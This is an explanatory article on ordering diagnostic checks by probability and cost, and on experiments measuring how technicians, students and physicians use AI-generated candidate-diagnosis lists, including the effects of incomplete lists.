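The ordering rule is much older than diagnostic classifiers. It belongs to search theory, where the problem is to find an object hidden in one of several boxes. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to a job-scheduling rule that Smith published in 1956. Blackwell and Black later independently solved the harder case in which the searcher can open the right box and still overlook the object. Flores and colleagues know of no earlier work that applied the rule to clinical decisions.

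Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse built the rule into a method called decision-theoretic troubleshooting in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (1994), and presented it to a wider audience in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995). They applied it to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. The probabilities come from a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each fault is and which symptoms it tends to produce. At each step, the program compares checking the component with the highest ratio (and repairing it if necessary), making another observation first, and calling for service. It then updates the probabilities and compares again.

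The program considers only one extra observation at a time, because planning the whole search in advance soon becomes unmanageable. For a device with five components and three possible observations, the full decision tree has nearly 340,000 endpoints. Looking one step ahead remains common. For example, *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) values a diagnostic test by how much it should reduce the cost of the task, minus the cost of the test.

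The option of calling for service also determines when to abandon the list. If a specialist is certain to fix the device at cost C, the technician following Heckerman and colleagues' procedure calls the specialist once 1/C is higher than every remaining ratio. Suppose a specialist costs as much as four hours of the technician's time, so 1/C is about 0.004 per minute. After ruling out the inlet and the shaft, the technician should still check the bearing, because its probability has risen from 0.45 to 0.69 and its ratio is now 0.008. If the bearing is sound, and each of the other nine faults is equally likely and takes an hour to check, their ratios are only 0.002, so the technician should call the specialist.

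*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Lín, 2013) lists the conditions under which the ratio order is optimal. The device must have exactly one fault. Each action must address only one fault, and its cost must not depend on what the technician has already done. There must be no separate questions or tests that help tell the faults apart. Under these conditions, ruling out one fault raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor, so an order calculated at the start remains the best throughout.

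In a workshop, the assumptions probably fail most often because checks share preparation. If opening the pump takes 80 minutes and inspecting either the bearing or the seal takes another 10, counting 90 minutes for each check ranks the seal much too low. Once the pump is open, the technician should usually look at both. Lín notes that efficient methods exist when the access steps form a simple tree, such as removing a cover and then a panel behind it. When several routes lead to the same part, or the technician has to reassemble the machine to find out whether a repair worked, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

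Testing parts in order of failure probability divided by cost can still be optimal when several faults may be present at once. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that this holds if parts fail independently and the operator only needs to establish whether any of them is faulty. When failures depend on one another, the problem is again hard.

The usual compromise is to recalculate the ratios after every failed action and try the action with the highest one next. For a device with one fault, and actions that may each fix several possible faults, Lín shows that this costs at most four times as much as the best plan. Lín also cites earlier studies in which such shortcuts came close to the optimum. A list of three candidates has only six possible orders, so a team can compare them all. Choosing checks that bear on several candidates at once is harder, and it matters most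 when the candidates share a cause.

### Checks that give wrong answers

Searches take longer on average when a check can miss a fault. In this example, probabilities and checking times are again equal, but each check detects a fault that is present only nine times out of ten. The technician checks all twelve faults and starts again if nothing turns up. By Lidbetter's formula, a search of N faults with detection probability d takes an average of N/d − (N − 1)/2 checks, which is 7.8 here instead of 6.5. With the list, the same reasoning gives 4.5 instead of 3.2. The list still saves 3.3 checks, because each round that misses the fault adds twelve checks with or without it.

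After three negative results, however, the technician still can't rule out the listed faults. Of every 100 breakdowns, 28 remain unsolved. In eight of these, the inspections missed a listed fault, and in the other 20, the true fault was never listed. Each listed fault therefore has a probability of about 9.5%, compared with about 7.9% for each of the other nine. If a second inspection is as reliable as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, the technician should recheck all three listed faults before trying anything new.

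Rechecking straight away saves only about a tenth of a check on average, and only if repeated checks make independent mistakes, which is a hard condition to meet. A technician who overlooked a hairline crack by torchlight will probably overlook it again. Lín's analysis assumes the opposite, that repeating a failed action never helps. In practice, a different kind of check is more likely to help than repeating the same one.

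False alarms change the order too. Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal Discrete Search with Imperfect Specificity*, extended search theory to searches that can seem to find the object in the wrong place. Flores and colleagues use that work to adjust the ratio:

priority = s × p / (c + f × C)

Here p is the probability of the fault and c is the time the check takes. The check detects the fault with probability s when it is present and raises a false alarm with probability f when it isn't, and C is the time needed to expose a false alarm. If the 25-minute shaft check detects 90% of misalignments but raises a false alarm 20% of the time when the shaft is aligned, and each false alarm leads to three hours of needless work, the check's effective time is 25 + 0.2 × 180 = 61 minutes. Its priority falls from 0.010 to 0.0037, below the bearing's 0.005 if the bearing check is conclusive.

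The formula assumes that errors in different checks are independent given the true fault, and that the extra work always exposes a false alarm. A false alarm is much more expensive if the technician replaces a sound shaft and stops looking for the fault.

### Time spent reading the list

A list takes time to read, and an explanation of each candidate takes longer. If a check takes ten minutes, the novice, who saves 3.3 checks, saves 33 minutes, so the few seconds spent reading three fault names hardly matter. The expert who goes back to their own order saves about 0.2 checks, or two minutes, so spending three minutes on an explanation would lose time overall. Reading time also matters when checks are quick, as when a network engineer can test a theory with one database query. Experiments are needed to show whether operators save time in practice.

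In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) designed displays for NASA's Mission Control, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines with a program that listed possible faults by probability. Horvitz and Barry valued extra information by how much it improved the engineer's expected decision, minus the harm from the delay while the engineer read it. By this measure, information that doesn't change the decision has no value, and it does net harm if reading it delays action. This applies to a list that only repeats what an expert was about to check, apart from any reassurance it gives.

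### When delay is dangerous

The probability-to-cost rule treats a minute of delay as equally bad whatever the fault. In medicine, this can put investigations in an unacceptable order. Flores and colleagues put the cost of investigating a suspected melanoma at $383.77 and that of a benign lesion at $75.15. Under the rule, a physician would investigate melanoma first only if it were more than five times as probable as the benign lesion.

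The same swapping argument works when some faults do more harm than others. Suppose each minute of delay does harm h when a particular fault is present, with the operator's time counted as part of h. The best order is then from highest to lowest p × h / c. For example, a patient with chest pain might have a 60% chance of a strained muscle and a 5% chance of a heart attack, and each check might take ten minutes. If a minute's delay is 100 times as harmful for a heart attack, the heart attack's priority is more than eight times that of the strained muscle. The program at Mission Control used a related idea and could prioritise faults by the expected harm from delay in reviewing them.

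Reordering the list doesn't help with a dangerous cause that isn't on it. In the first pump example, the search takes 6.5 checks without the list, 2 when the list contains the true fault, and 8 when it doesn't. Over all breakdowns, the average gain is 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 checks and the average loss is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The list therefore does more harm than good if delay is over twelve times as harmful in the breakdowns it misses as in the others. For the expert who returns to their own order, the average gain is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 checks and the average loss may be as much as 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. In that worst case, the list does more harm than good if delay is over a third more harmful in the missed breakdowns.

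Such differences could arise in a hospital, where the rare diseases a classifier tends to omit may include some of the most urgent. A physician can guard against this by checking for a few dangerous conditions before reading the list, if those checks are quick.

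## Do people diagnose better with a short list?

The calculations so far assume that operators will find the true cause if it is on the list. In experiments, people often choose a wrong answer even when the right one is listed. Most controlled studies still find that people are more accurate with suggestions from a good model than with no help, often by about ten percentage points. There is less evidence that several suggestions work better than one. In some studies, the model alone did better than the people using it.

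### Variable lists against lists of three

The clearest comparison of list types is a randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues. It used the three tasks described earlier: naming the object in a photograph, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name refers to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a variable-length list from conformal prediction. All participants chose from 10 or 20 options that stayed on the screen. Those with a list knew how often such lists contained the right answer, and they could choose an option that wasn't on it. The researchers showed each photograph for only 0.22 seconds to make that task harder.

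On all three tasks, people did best with the variable lists. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with variable lists, compared with 55.4% with lists of three. People did better with lists of three than with no list for emotions and names, but for photographs the difference could have been due to chance. The variable lists contained the right answer slightly less often than the lists of three on every task, so coverage can't explain their advantage.

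That leaves two explanations. The variable lists were shorter on average, and people could also judge the model's confidence from their length. The trial can't separate the two, but a follow-up with another 50 people offers a little evidence. Cresswell and colleagues used the same emotion model to make longer variable lists, averaging 2.77 entries instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of any given length, but fewer lists had just one entry, the length at which people were most accurate.

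Much of the benefit may therefore come from cases in which the list contains a single confident answer. If so, a tool that showed a single answer, and only when its confidence was high, might do nearly as well, but the trial didn't include such a tool.

Another follow-up swapped the image model for a weaker one, whose first guess was right in 61.1% of cases instead of 83.3%. The stronger model helped people much more with variable lists than with lists of three. Its variable lists often had only one entry.

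The lists had no consistent effect on speed. People with variable lists were the fastest on two tasks, but people without a list were the fastest at labelling emotions. The only differences too large to attribute to chance were on the naming task, where people were faster with variable lists than with either alternative. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the time spent reading and weighing a list can cancel out the time saved by considering fewer options.

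People made many errors even with the best lists. The emotion lists contained the right answer in 91.8% of cases, but people chose it in at most 59.1%, so in about a third of cases they picked a wrong answer when the right one was on the list. They had only the comment itself and couldn't check their choice, whereas a technician can open the pump and look at the bearing. Experiments like this measure how well people judge between candidates, so they may understate the value of a list to someone who can test each candidate conclusively. The same is true of most of the medical studies below, in which physicians name diagnoses without ordering any tests.

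### Long lists and blurred photographs

A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions from the model. The others saw its first guess or its first ten guesses, with probabilities, or a list of varying length, without probabilities, that was designed to include the correct label 95% of the time. Everyone could search the full set of labels.

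The researchers added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of the 16 photographs, which made them unlike the ones the model was trained on. They also classed each photograph as easy or hard for the model, counting it as hard if the model gave the right label a probability below about 0.49.

On the easy altered photographs, where all three displays always contained the right label, people were right 89.6% of the time with only the first guess, 85.7% with ten guesses and 79.5% with the variable lists. Short variable lists seemed to work better on hard photographs without added blur or snow. With lists averaging eight entries, accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.5% for ten guesses and 55.6% for one, though the margins of error overlapped. On another group of hard photographs, where the variable lists averaged more than 50 entries, people using them were right only 52.8% of the time.

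The hard altered photographs produced the largest differences:

| | No help | First guess | First ten | Variable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lists averaging 30 entries** | | | | |
| Display contained the right label | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| People chose the right label | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| **Lists averaging 91 entries** | | | | |
| Display contained the right label | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
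| People chose the right label | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first group, people given variable lists were nearly twice as accurate as people without help. In the second, the variable lists made no difference, while the shorter displays, which rarely contained the right label, lowered accuracy. A list of 91 candidates is little help in deciding where to look first, but it didn't mislead people.

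These comparisons are less certain than they seem from the number of participants, because each group contained only ten photographs and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between photographs. Unaided people may have done twice as well on the second group only because those ten photographs were easier for people.

Over all 16 photographs, people were right in 41% of cases without help. Accuracy was higher with help and hardly depended on the display, at 63% with the first guess, 64% with ten guesses and 66% with variable lists.

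### Why the two experiments differ

List length is the most obvious difference. Cresswell and colleagues' variable lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 entries. Jessica Hullman, who worked on the other study, reports in a blog post that its lists averaged about 11 entries for easy unaltered photographs and 30 for hard ones, and about 17 and 61 for altered photographs. With 1,000 possible labels, lists must be much longer to reach 95% coverage, which gives people more to read.

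The two studies also compared the variable lists with different displays. Cresswell and colleagues used lists of three without probabilities or any indication of order, so people could judge the model's confidence only from the variable lists. Zhang and colleagues put probabilities next to the fixed displays, so someone who saw "minivan, 97%" could tell that the model was confident without relying on a list's length. This removed the variable lists' main advantage, and on easy photographs those lists gave people extra entries to read.

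On hard altered photographs, the variable lists did better mostly because they still contained the right label when the other lists had lost it. Coverage was therefore far from equal in the table above, unlike in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, where it was nearly equal. For this reason, Hullman says the results are more informative about situations in which people use conformal prediction because they expect it to hold up better when conditions change. She doubts that anyone would have a good hunch about that in practice. Such a hunch can be badly wrong, as the kidney disease models described earlier show.

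*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or method works best for people. But both of these experiments indicate that a variable list is most useful when it is usually very short and nothing else on the screen shows the operator how confident the model is. A maintenance team whose pump classifier already shows well-calibrated probabilities may gain little from letting the list length vary.

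### Clinicians with suggested diagnoses

Neither experiment involved experts. *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Way, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of clinicians here. It tested a tool that interpreted photographs and medical histories. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners each reviewed 1,048 past cases covering 120 skin conditions, alternating between batches of 50 with the tool and 50 without it.

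With the AI tool's help, the physicians' agreement with a panel of three dermatologists rose from 48% to 58%, and the nurse practitioners' agreement rose from 46% to 58%. The median review took five to seven seconds longer. A panel can be wrong, though, and the biopsy evidence was weaker. For lesions that a biopsy had shown to be malignant, precancerous or benign, agreement with the biopsy rose by eight percentage points among nurse practitioners and three among physicians, and the physicians' increase could have been chance.

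General physicians gained even more on very difficult cases. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of AMIE, the Google system from the Boston clinic study. Twenty internists read 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with two assigned to each case. Both first wrote their own list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet searches and reference works, while the other could also question AMIE.

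Before any help, 33.6% of the physicians' lists contained the true diagnosis. That rose to 44.5% with search and 51.8% with AMIE. With AMIE, physicians added the true diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11. With search, they added it to 37 and dropped it from 12. So when a study compares AI only with no help, some of the improvement it measures would also have come from an ordinary search.

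AMIE made almost no difference to the physicians' first choice. They put the true diagnosis at the top in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. The benefit was a broader list, which was also slightly longer, averaging 7.6 entries compared with 6.9 for search. The extra two-thirds of an entry probably accounts for some of the seven-point difference between AMIE and search, but is unlikely to account for all of it. Having the true diagnosis in fifth place is useful if the next step is to order tests, but it may not be if the next step is to start treatment.

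A more recent trial found a similar pattern in live conversation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The cases came from a set of 40 chosen for difficulty. In 140 of the consultations, the physician could see an assistant's running list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. The physician then submitted up to three diagnoses.

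After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the submitted diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was correct in 57% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer on average. The assistant's suggested questions may have helped as much as its list did, and the physicians without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

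Not every study finds a benefit. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2024 study, radiologists listed three diagnoses for each reading. The list included the right one in 181 of 240 readings without AI and 188 with it, a difference too small to rule out chance. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, calls the evidence mixed. The review includes a randomised trial of 50 clinicians, mostly internists, whose diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better with GPT-4 than with conventional resources.

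The models in all of these studies are now old. The skin study took place in 2020, and McDuff and colleagues built AMIE on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023. Even the trial published in September 2026 ran in spring 2025 with GPT-4o. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 29.2% of the *New England Journal* cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has since solved 83.2% of a similar set with a single answer, although it could ask for more information.

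Newer models can also produce nearly complete lists on narrower tasks. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a 2026 study of written findings from brain scans, a model was right for 87.1% of patients when asked for one diagnosis and 97.6% when asked for three. Some of that gain comes from patients with two diagnoses, for whom a single answer can never be fully correct. Better models should make lists more helpful to physicians, but we can't tell how much more from the older studies.

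### Who gains most

The previous section's calculations suggested that experts have less to gain from a list, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In the skin study, nurse practitioners improved slightly more than physicians and ended up performing as well as they did. In the radiology study, the least experienced readers improved the most.

Cusacovich and colleagues report much larger differences. The assistant raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points for the quarter of physicians who did worst without it, but accuracy fell by 3.0 points for the best quarter, which could have been chance. Accuracy rose by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter.

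These figures almost certainly exaggerate the pattern. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one in which unassisted physicians did badly, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If any physician has a 50% chance of solving a case, with or without the assistant, three unassisted physicians will all fail one time in eight, and the case will then count as one of the hardest. Assisted physicians will still solve it half the time, so a useless assistant will appear to have raised accuracy by 50 percentage points. The same effect makes the assistant look harmful on cases that all the unassisted physicians happened to solve. Cusacovich and colleagues call these results exploratory. A better test would measure each case's difficulty and each physician's skill beforehand, using separate consultations.

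People with very little skill may be unable to use even good suggestions. Lutton (2026) reports on a trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which members of the public tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. They were right in 7.9% of cases with web searches and 22.8% with an AI tool. A third group used what looked like the same sort of tool, but a panel of dermatologists supplied its answers. Accuracy rose to 36.2%, but people still got nearly two-thirds of the cases wrong.

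### One suggestion or several

None of the medical studies above randomly assigned physicians to see one diagnosis or several from the same model. The nearest comparison is the photograph experiment, where people were almost equally accurate overall whether they saw one guess, ten guesses or a list of variable length.

The 2026 review describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits from everyday practice in which clinicians could see an AI system's list of diagnoses. They chose the first diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and a lower-ranked one in another 23.3%, for a total of 84.2%. A tool that gave a single answer wouldn't have shown those lower-ranked diagnoses, so including them might matter. But these percentages only measure how often clinicians agreed with the list. Nobody independently established which diagnosis was right in every visit, and seeing the list may have influenced the clinicians'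 choices.

People can also dislike being given several suggestions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians saw a recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. The experiment concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and the evidence on this point comes from a few written comments. Six participants, five of them in the group with several options, described confusion or discomfort when the suggestions conflicted. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Seven said the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of those had seen a single recommendation.

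Conflicting treatments are harder to handle than competing diagnoses, because the physician may have to commit to one treatment immediately. A list of possible faults is easier to use if it comes with a check for each, because the technician can then inspect, for example, the bearing and the shaft before deciding between them.

### Assisted people against the model alone

A list can make people more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the model. This table compares the two in the 600-person photograph experiment, the study of internists using AMIE, and a further study of trainee doctors:

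| Task | People alone | People with a list | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs, many of them altered | 41% | 66% | 58% |
| Internists on difficult cases, first diagnosis | 15.9% | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Internists on difficult cases, up to ten diagnoses | 33.6% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Trainee doctors diagnosing skin lesions, first diagnosis | 46.5% | 58.3% | 53.5% |

The 58% in the first row is calculated from the mix of photographs that each participant saw. This mix makes people look better relative to the model, since half of the photographs were chosen because they were hard for the model. Still, people clearly saw things that the model missed. On the hard altered photographs, the model's first guess was right for one picture in 20, while unaided people were right about a quarter of the time in one group and half the time in the other.

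The last row comes from *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, a 2022 study with real patients. After seeing an algorithm's three suggestions, the trainees changed their first diagnosis in 41 of 144 cases. The new diagnosis was right in 29 and wrong in 12. Trainees with suggestions outperformed the algorithm by only seven cases, so the result is suggestive at best. A plausible explanation is that the trainees had met the patients and could combine what they had learned with the algorithm's suggestions.

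In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, the model alone was more accurate than people with lists at labelling emotions (67.2% to 59.1%) and at classifying names. People did better than the model on the photographs, even without a list. The emotion and name models had trained on examples from the same collections as their test questions, unlike the image model. Judging the emotion in a Reddit comment is partly a matter of convention, so the emotion model may have done better partly because it had learned how that collection's labellers used words such as "approval" and "admiration".

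The photograph results also varied by object. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets, and people tended to do worse on these with its lists than without them. On candles and sandals, people with lists did better than either the model or people without help. An average over all objects hides both effects. A maintenance team could look for the same pattern by comparing its technicians' accuracy on each fault with the classifier's.

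People can do worse than the model even when they have more information. The internists could see scans and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE had only the text of each case, yet AMIE alone did better than internists who used it. In interviews, clinicians said they had tended to stick to their initial diagnoses. McDuff and colleagues note that asking them to write down a list before seeing AMIE's may have made this worse. Cusacovich and colleagues found no clear difference between assisted physicians and the assistant alone, but their study was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

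The pump technician has good reason to depart from the classifier's ranking when they know something the sensors don't record, such as that a colleague replaced the bearing last week or that there is a rattle at the inlet. A technician who sees only the same sensor readings has much less reason to depart from it, and is probably more useful checking the candidates than guessing which is right.

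## What happens when the true cause is not on the list?

The pump classifier leaves the true fault off its list of three in 20 out of 100 breakdowns. If every check gives a clear answer, the only harm is three wasted checks. The harm is greater if the technician accepts one of the three anyway, or dismisses the true fault because it isn't on the list. Experiments suggest that people make both mistakes, but most of these experiments are too small to show how often.

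### How an incomplete list misleads

Suppose a pump's true fault is a leaking seal, which isn't on the list. The technician opens the pump and finds a bearing with some wear, which most old bearings have. The technician replaces the bearing and stops looking before finding the leak.

A list can also change how the technician interprets new evidence. A faint knock could come from the bearing or from a loose mounting bolt. If only the bearing is on the list, the technician may take the knock as a sign of bearing trouble, and each ambiguous reading then seems to strengthen the case for the wrong fault.

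The technician would be partly right to reason that the classifier would have listed the seal if it were the cause. If all twelve faults were equally likely at the start, each had a probability of 8.3%. With 80% coverage, the nine unlisted faults share the remaining 20%, or 2.2% each, so it makes sense to check the seal later. But the seal is still a possible cause, and its probability rises to 11% once the technician has ruled out the three listed faults.

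A cause's absence from the list is much weaker evidence against it if the classifier usually misses that cause. In the earlier example, the list omitted the true cause in 82% of the cases where that cause was rare. If that rate holds for a particular rare cause, its absence from the list lowers its odds by at most 18%. A cause that has no label can never appear on the list, so its absence is no evidence against it.

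Studies of diagnosis lists distinguish commission errors, in which the operator accepts a wrong suggestion from the tool, from omission errors, in which the operator rejects or overlooks a correct one. An omission error can happen only if the true cause is on the list. Aviation researchers often use "omission error" to mean a pilot's failure to notice a problem because no alarm went off. Commission errors are one result of automation bias, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them.

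### Students with a list of 17 diagnoses

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), 90 medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. They watched a 30-second video of an actor playing each patient, then chose from 30 tests (such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds) and interpreted the results themselves.

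One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. For each of these students, the list included the right diagnosis for three patients and omitted it for the other three. Kämmer and colleagues used two versions of the list, so each patient's diagnosis was listed for some students and missing for others.

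| | No list | Wrote down own ideas | List with the answer | List without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Time per case (min:s) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |
| Tests used | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |

A list that included the true cause clearly helped, raising accuracy by 23 percentage points over no list after adjustment for case difficulty (uncertainty range 11 to 34). A list that omitted the true cause lowered accuracy by an estimated 3 points after the same adjustment, but the uncertainty range runs from a 15-point loss to a 9-point gain, so the experiment can't show whether an incomplete list did any harm.

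It does offer some evidence against early stopping. Students with an incomplete list used about as many tests as students without a list and spent 81 seconds longer on each case. Writing down their ideas probably accounts for part of the extra time, since students who did so without a list took 29 seconds longer than those who only gave a final diagnosis.

The last row of the table suggests that the trouble may lie in how students chose among the diagnoses they had thought of. They thought of the right diagnosis about as often with an incomplete list as with no list. If their final diagnosis always came from what they had written down, those with the incomplete list chose the right diagnosis in about 65% of the cases where they had thought of it, compared with 77% for those with no list. The gap is small enough to be chance. If it is real, students may have discounted an idea because it wasn't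 on the list, or read the test results in favour of one that was.

The rise in confidence is better established. Students with an incomplete list were about ten points more confident, after adjustment, than students without a list, but they were no more accurate. An operator in that position has less reason to keep looking or ask a colleague.

This list was a checklist for breathlessness, the same for all six patients. A list that an AI system has drawn up for one patient could carry more authority, which might make the diagnosis better or worse.

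### Physicians with an AI system's list

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 case histories, which an automated system had compiled by questioning real patients. Half of the physicians also saw the system's ten most likely diagnoses. Harada and colleagues chose the cases so that this list contained the right diagnosis in eight and omitted it in the other eight. The physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses.

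When the right diagnosis wasn't on the list, physicians who saw the list included that diagnosis in 30.7% of their answers, compared with 38.6% for physicians without the list. When it was on the list, the figures were 84.1% with the list and 72.7% without. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 and p = 0.10), and these p-values are probably too low because the test treated all the answers as independent, although each physician gave 16. Accuracy over all cases was almost the same with the list (57.4%) as without it (56.3%). The median time per case was 103 seconds with the list and 90 without, a difference that could also be due to chance, and the two-minute limit left little room for a longer search.

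The list does not explain the whole drop from 84.1% to 30.7%. Physicians who never saw it also did far worse on the cases that the system missed, so those cases were harder for everyone.

In the trial by Harada and colleagues, physicians with the list made omission errors in 14 of the 88 answers where the right diagnosis was listed (15.9%). Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses in 24 of 88 answers, so the list didn't cause the omission errors. The physicians who made them failed to use the help it offered. The trial counted a commission error when every diagnosis a physician wrote was wrong and came from the list. That happened in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%), but some physicians would have thought of the same wrong diagnoses unaided.

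*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same trial, counted how many of the physicians' written diagnoses also appeared on the system's list. When the list lacked the right answer, 56.1% of the diagnoses from physicians who had seen the list matched an entry, compared with 39.9% from physicians who hadn't. The list therefore seems to account for about 16 percentage points of the matches. When the list contained the right answer, the figures were 84.1% and 70.9%, a difference of 13 points.

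Harada and colleagues conclude that physicians could tell to some degree when the list was wrong, because their diagnoses matched it less often in those cases. That conclusion looks doubtful, since the match rate fell slightly more among physicians who never saw the list (31 points) than among those who did (28 points). The list therefore influenced physicians' diagnoses about as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

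The list influenced interns most. Their diagnoses matched it 27 percentage points more often when they had seen it, compared with seven points for attending physicians, a difference that could be chance. Most interns said they looked at the list right after reading the case, whereas most of the others formed their own ideas first. But only three interns saw the list, so this is weak evidence about interns in general.

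The losses can be larger, as they were for one small group of altered photographs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

### The coverage at which gains and losses cancel

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a list must contain the true cause to improve accuracy on average. If G is the gain in accuracy when the true cause is listed and L is the loss when it isn't, the two cancel at:

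break-even coverage = L / (G + L)

In the experiment by Kämmer and colleagues, the unadjusted gain was 26 percentage points and the loss was 6, which gives a break-even coverage of 6/32, or about 19%. In the trial by Harada and colleagues, the gain was 11.4 points and the loss was 7.9, which gives about 41%. This differs from the break-even for search effort, which depends only on how many checks the operator makes.

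The estimates are very uncertain. If incomplete lists do no harm, which is consistent with both studies, the break-even is zero. The adjusted figures from Kämmer and colleagues give a break-even of about 12%, but it would be 39% if the true loss were 15 points, the far end of the margin of error. In the Japanese trial, the break-even would have moved from 41% to 44% if the physicians who saw no list had correctly answered one more of the cases whose list contained the answer.

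If the Japanese estimates held for the pump technician, a list that included the true cause 80% of the time would raise accuracy by 0.8 × 11.4 − 0.2 × 7.9 = 7.5 percentage points. That gain would still be worthwhile, though people might respond differently to a list that is usually right.

The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. If the causes missing from the list are the more dangerous ones, and a wrong diagnosis in those cases does five times as much harm, the break-even rises from 19% to 54% with the students' figures and from 41% to 78% with the physicians'. A list could therefore improve average accuracy and still cause more harm than it prevents.

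An accuracy score also counts "don't know" the same as a wrong diagnosis. But a physician who records "don't know" will probably keep investigating, while one who has confidently accepted a wrong diagnosis from a list may start treatment.

### How often real lists are incomplete

The 50% coverage in the Japanese trial was realistic for that kind of system. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022) studied outpatients at a community hospital who used AI Monshin, an automated history-taking system, and were unexpectedly admitted within two weeks. Doctors eventually confirmed a diagnosis for 138 of these patients, and the system's list of ten possible diagnoses had included it for 69 of them.

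In a later study at the same hospital, *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* (Harada, Tomiyama and colleagues, 2023), the final diagnosis was on the list for 47 of 103 patients, or 46%. Coverage was 58% for common diseases but only 26% for diseases that affect no more than one person in 2,000, which is well below the 41% break-even from the trial. The two studies cover overlapping periods. Both include only patients who were later admitted, so coverage among ordinary outpatients could be quite different.

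Adding the lists from two other diagnostic programs raised coverage from 46% to 65%, but gave the physician up to 30 candidates. When the researchers combined the three lists into a new top ten, coverage was only 52%.

In the study by Kawamura and colleagues, reviewers judged that physicians had made a diagnostic error at the first visit in 7.2% of cases where the list included the final diagnosis and 15.9% of cases where it didn't. The difference could be due to chance, and the cases the system missed may have been harder. The individual errors are more informative about how a list could mislead.

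One patient was a 77-year-old woman with palpitations. The resident diagnosed heart failure, which was tenth on the list. The patient actually had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), which wasn't on the list and took two days to diagnose. This was a commission error in which the missing cause was dangerous, although nobody can know whether the resident would have chosen heart failure without the list. For another patient, a 55-year-old man with rectal bleeding, the right diagnosis was first on the list. The resident chose the third entry instead, which was both an omission error and a commission error.

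Newer systems often do better. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), the first three diagnoses from Google's AMIE included the right one in 92% of eye cases. Rare diseases remain harder. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the hospital records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right diagnosis in its list of ten in 70.3% of cases. Models released since then may well include it more often.

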